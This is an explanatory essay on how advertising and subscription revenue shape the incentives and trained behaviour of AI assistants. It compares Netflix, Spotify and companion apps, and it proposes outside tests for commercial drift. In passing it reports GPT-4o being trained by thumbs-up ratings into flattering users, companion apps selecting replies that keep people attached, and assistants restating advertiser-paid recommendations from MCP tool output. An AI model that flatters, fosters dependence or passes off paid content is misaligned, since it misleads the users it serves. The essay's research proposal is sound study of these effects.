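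*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, according to companies' official positions as of May 2026, ChatGPT, Microsoft's assistant and Google's AI search carried paid ads and Claude did not. Perplexity, an AI search company, has abandoned advertising, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers.

A company's promise of an ad-free assistant covers only what the company controls. Assistants increasingly rely on outside tools, many of them reached through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data in a standard format. *Ads for Agents* (2026) surveyed public MCP servers and found some that put ads in their tools' output. Someone who pays for an ad-free assistant and connects it to such a server may still get recommendations that an advertiser paid for, and the assistant may restate them in its own words.

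Anthropic overstates its case when it says that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. The company earns money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, so it also has an incentive to win renewals and increase usage. These incentives may well be better for users than those created by advertising. Anthropic has left open the possibility of changing its approach, and has promised to be transparent about its reasons if it does.

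### Whether subscriptions protect users

Netflix is the clearest example of what a subscription-funded recommender optimized, because it had no ads until 2022. In 2015, two of its executives explained that the company used A/B tests to judge how changes to its recommender affected cancellations and how much people watched. They had found that people who watched more were more likely to stay, and they estimated that the recommender and related personalization were worth over $1 billion a year, mainly because they reduced cancellations. Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, said in 2017 that Netflix competed with sleep.

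Netflix therefore pursued viewing time even though it charged a flat fee. It did not sell viewers' attention to advertisers, but it used that attention to predict renewals. Spotify, which earns most of its revenue from subscribers, has also worked on recommending podcasts that people will return to over the following weeks. Aiming for repeat listening discourages clickbait, but it can also favour anything that builds a habit, whether or not people are glad of the habit.

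Neither company's experience shows that its recommender harmed anyone. Both companies also had a fixed catalogue. An extra hour with an assistant requires a kind of computing that an extra hour of viewing or listening doesn't, so an assistant's developer has a stronger reason to let a subscriber finish quickly and leave.

That protection is weakest for companion apps. They can run on small, cheap models, as Chai's did, so heavy use costs the company little. Character.AI, which let people talk to fictional characters, sold a subscription for about $10 a month and also showed ads to people who didn't pay, so the effects of the two can't be separated in its record. But much of the problem would remain with subscriptions alone. A subscriber may cancel after making friends elsewhere, so the company gains if the user stays attached to the app. Chai had already selected replies that kept people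 coming back.

A programmer renews for different reasons. If a coding agent finishes a project well, its user will probably have another project, so the company keeps the customer by doing good work. Subscriptions therefore reward different behaviour depending on why people renew. It is also hard to credit the fee for any better behaviour by assistants that businesses pay for, because those customers mostly buy work they can check and would probably punish bad work under any pricing.

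### From an incentive to a trained behaviour

A price list can show that a company would profit from a certain behaviour, but not that its model has learned that behaviour. Revenue can change a model's behaviour only if the company measures something connected with revenue and uses that measure in training or to choose between versions, and the model is able to raise it.

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it presumably wants people to keep chatting with its assistant. But training on users' heart reactions taught the assistant to say goodbye. OpenAI depended on subscriptions and business customers when thumbs-up ratings helped teach GPT-4o to flatter users. In both cases, the business model would have been a poor predictor of what the assistant learned.

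Revenue probably matters more over a longer period, because it affects which measures a company keeps and which faults it tolerates. A company that depends on subscription renewals may tolerate some flattery because users enjoy it. If most of the revenue comes from advertising, the company may be slow to fix an assistant that mentions products too often. The assistant's behavior would change gradually over many versions, and no single decision would account for the change.

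Researchers outside the companies could look for that drift by sending the same questions to each new version of several assistants, some with ads and some without. They could then count how often the replies suggest something to buy, invite another message, or end once they have answered the question. Comparing ChatGPT's free and paid plans would not be enough, because if the same model serves both, any influence from advertising would also affect the replies that people get on paid plans without ads.
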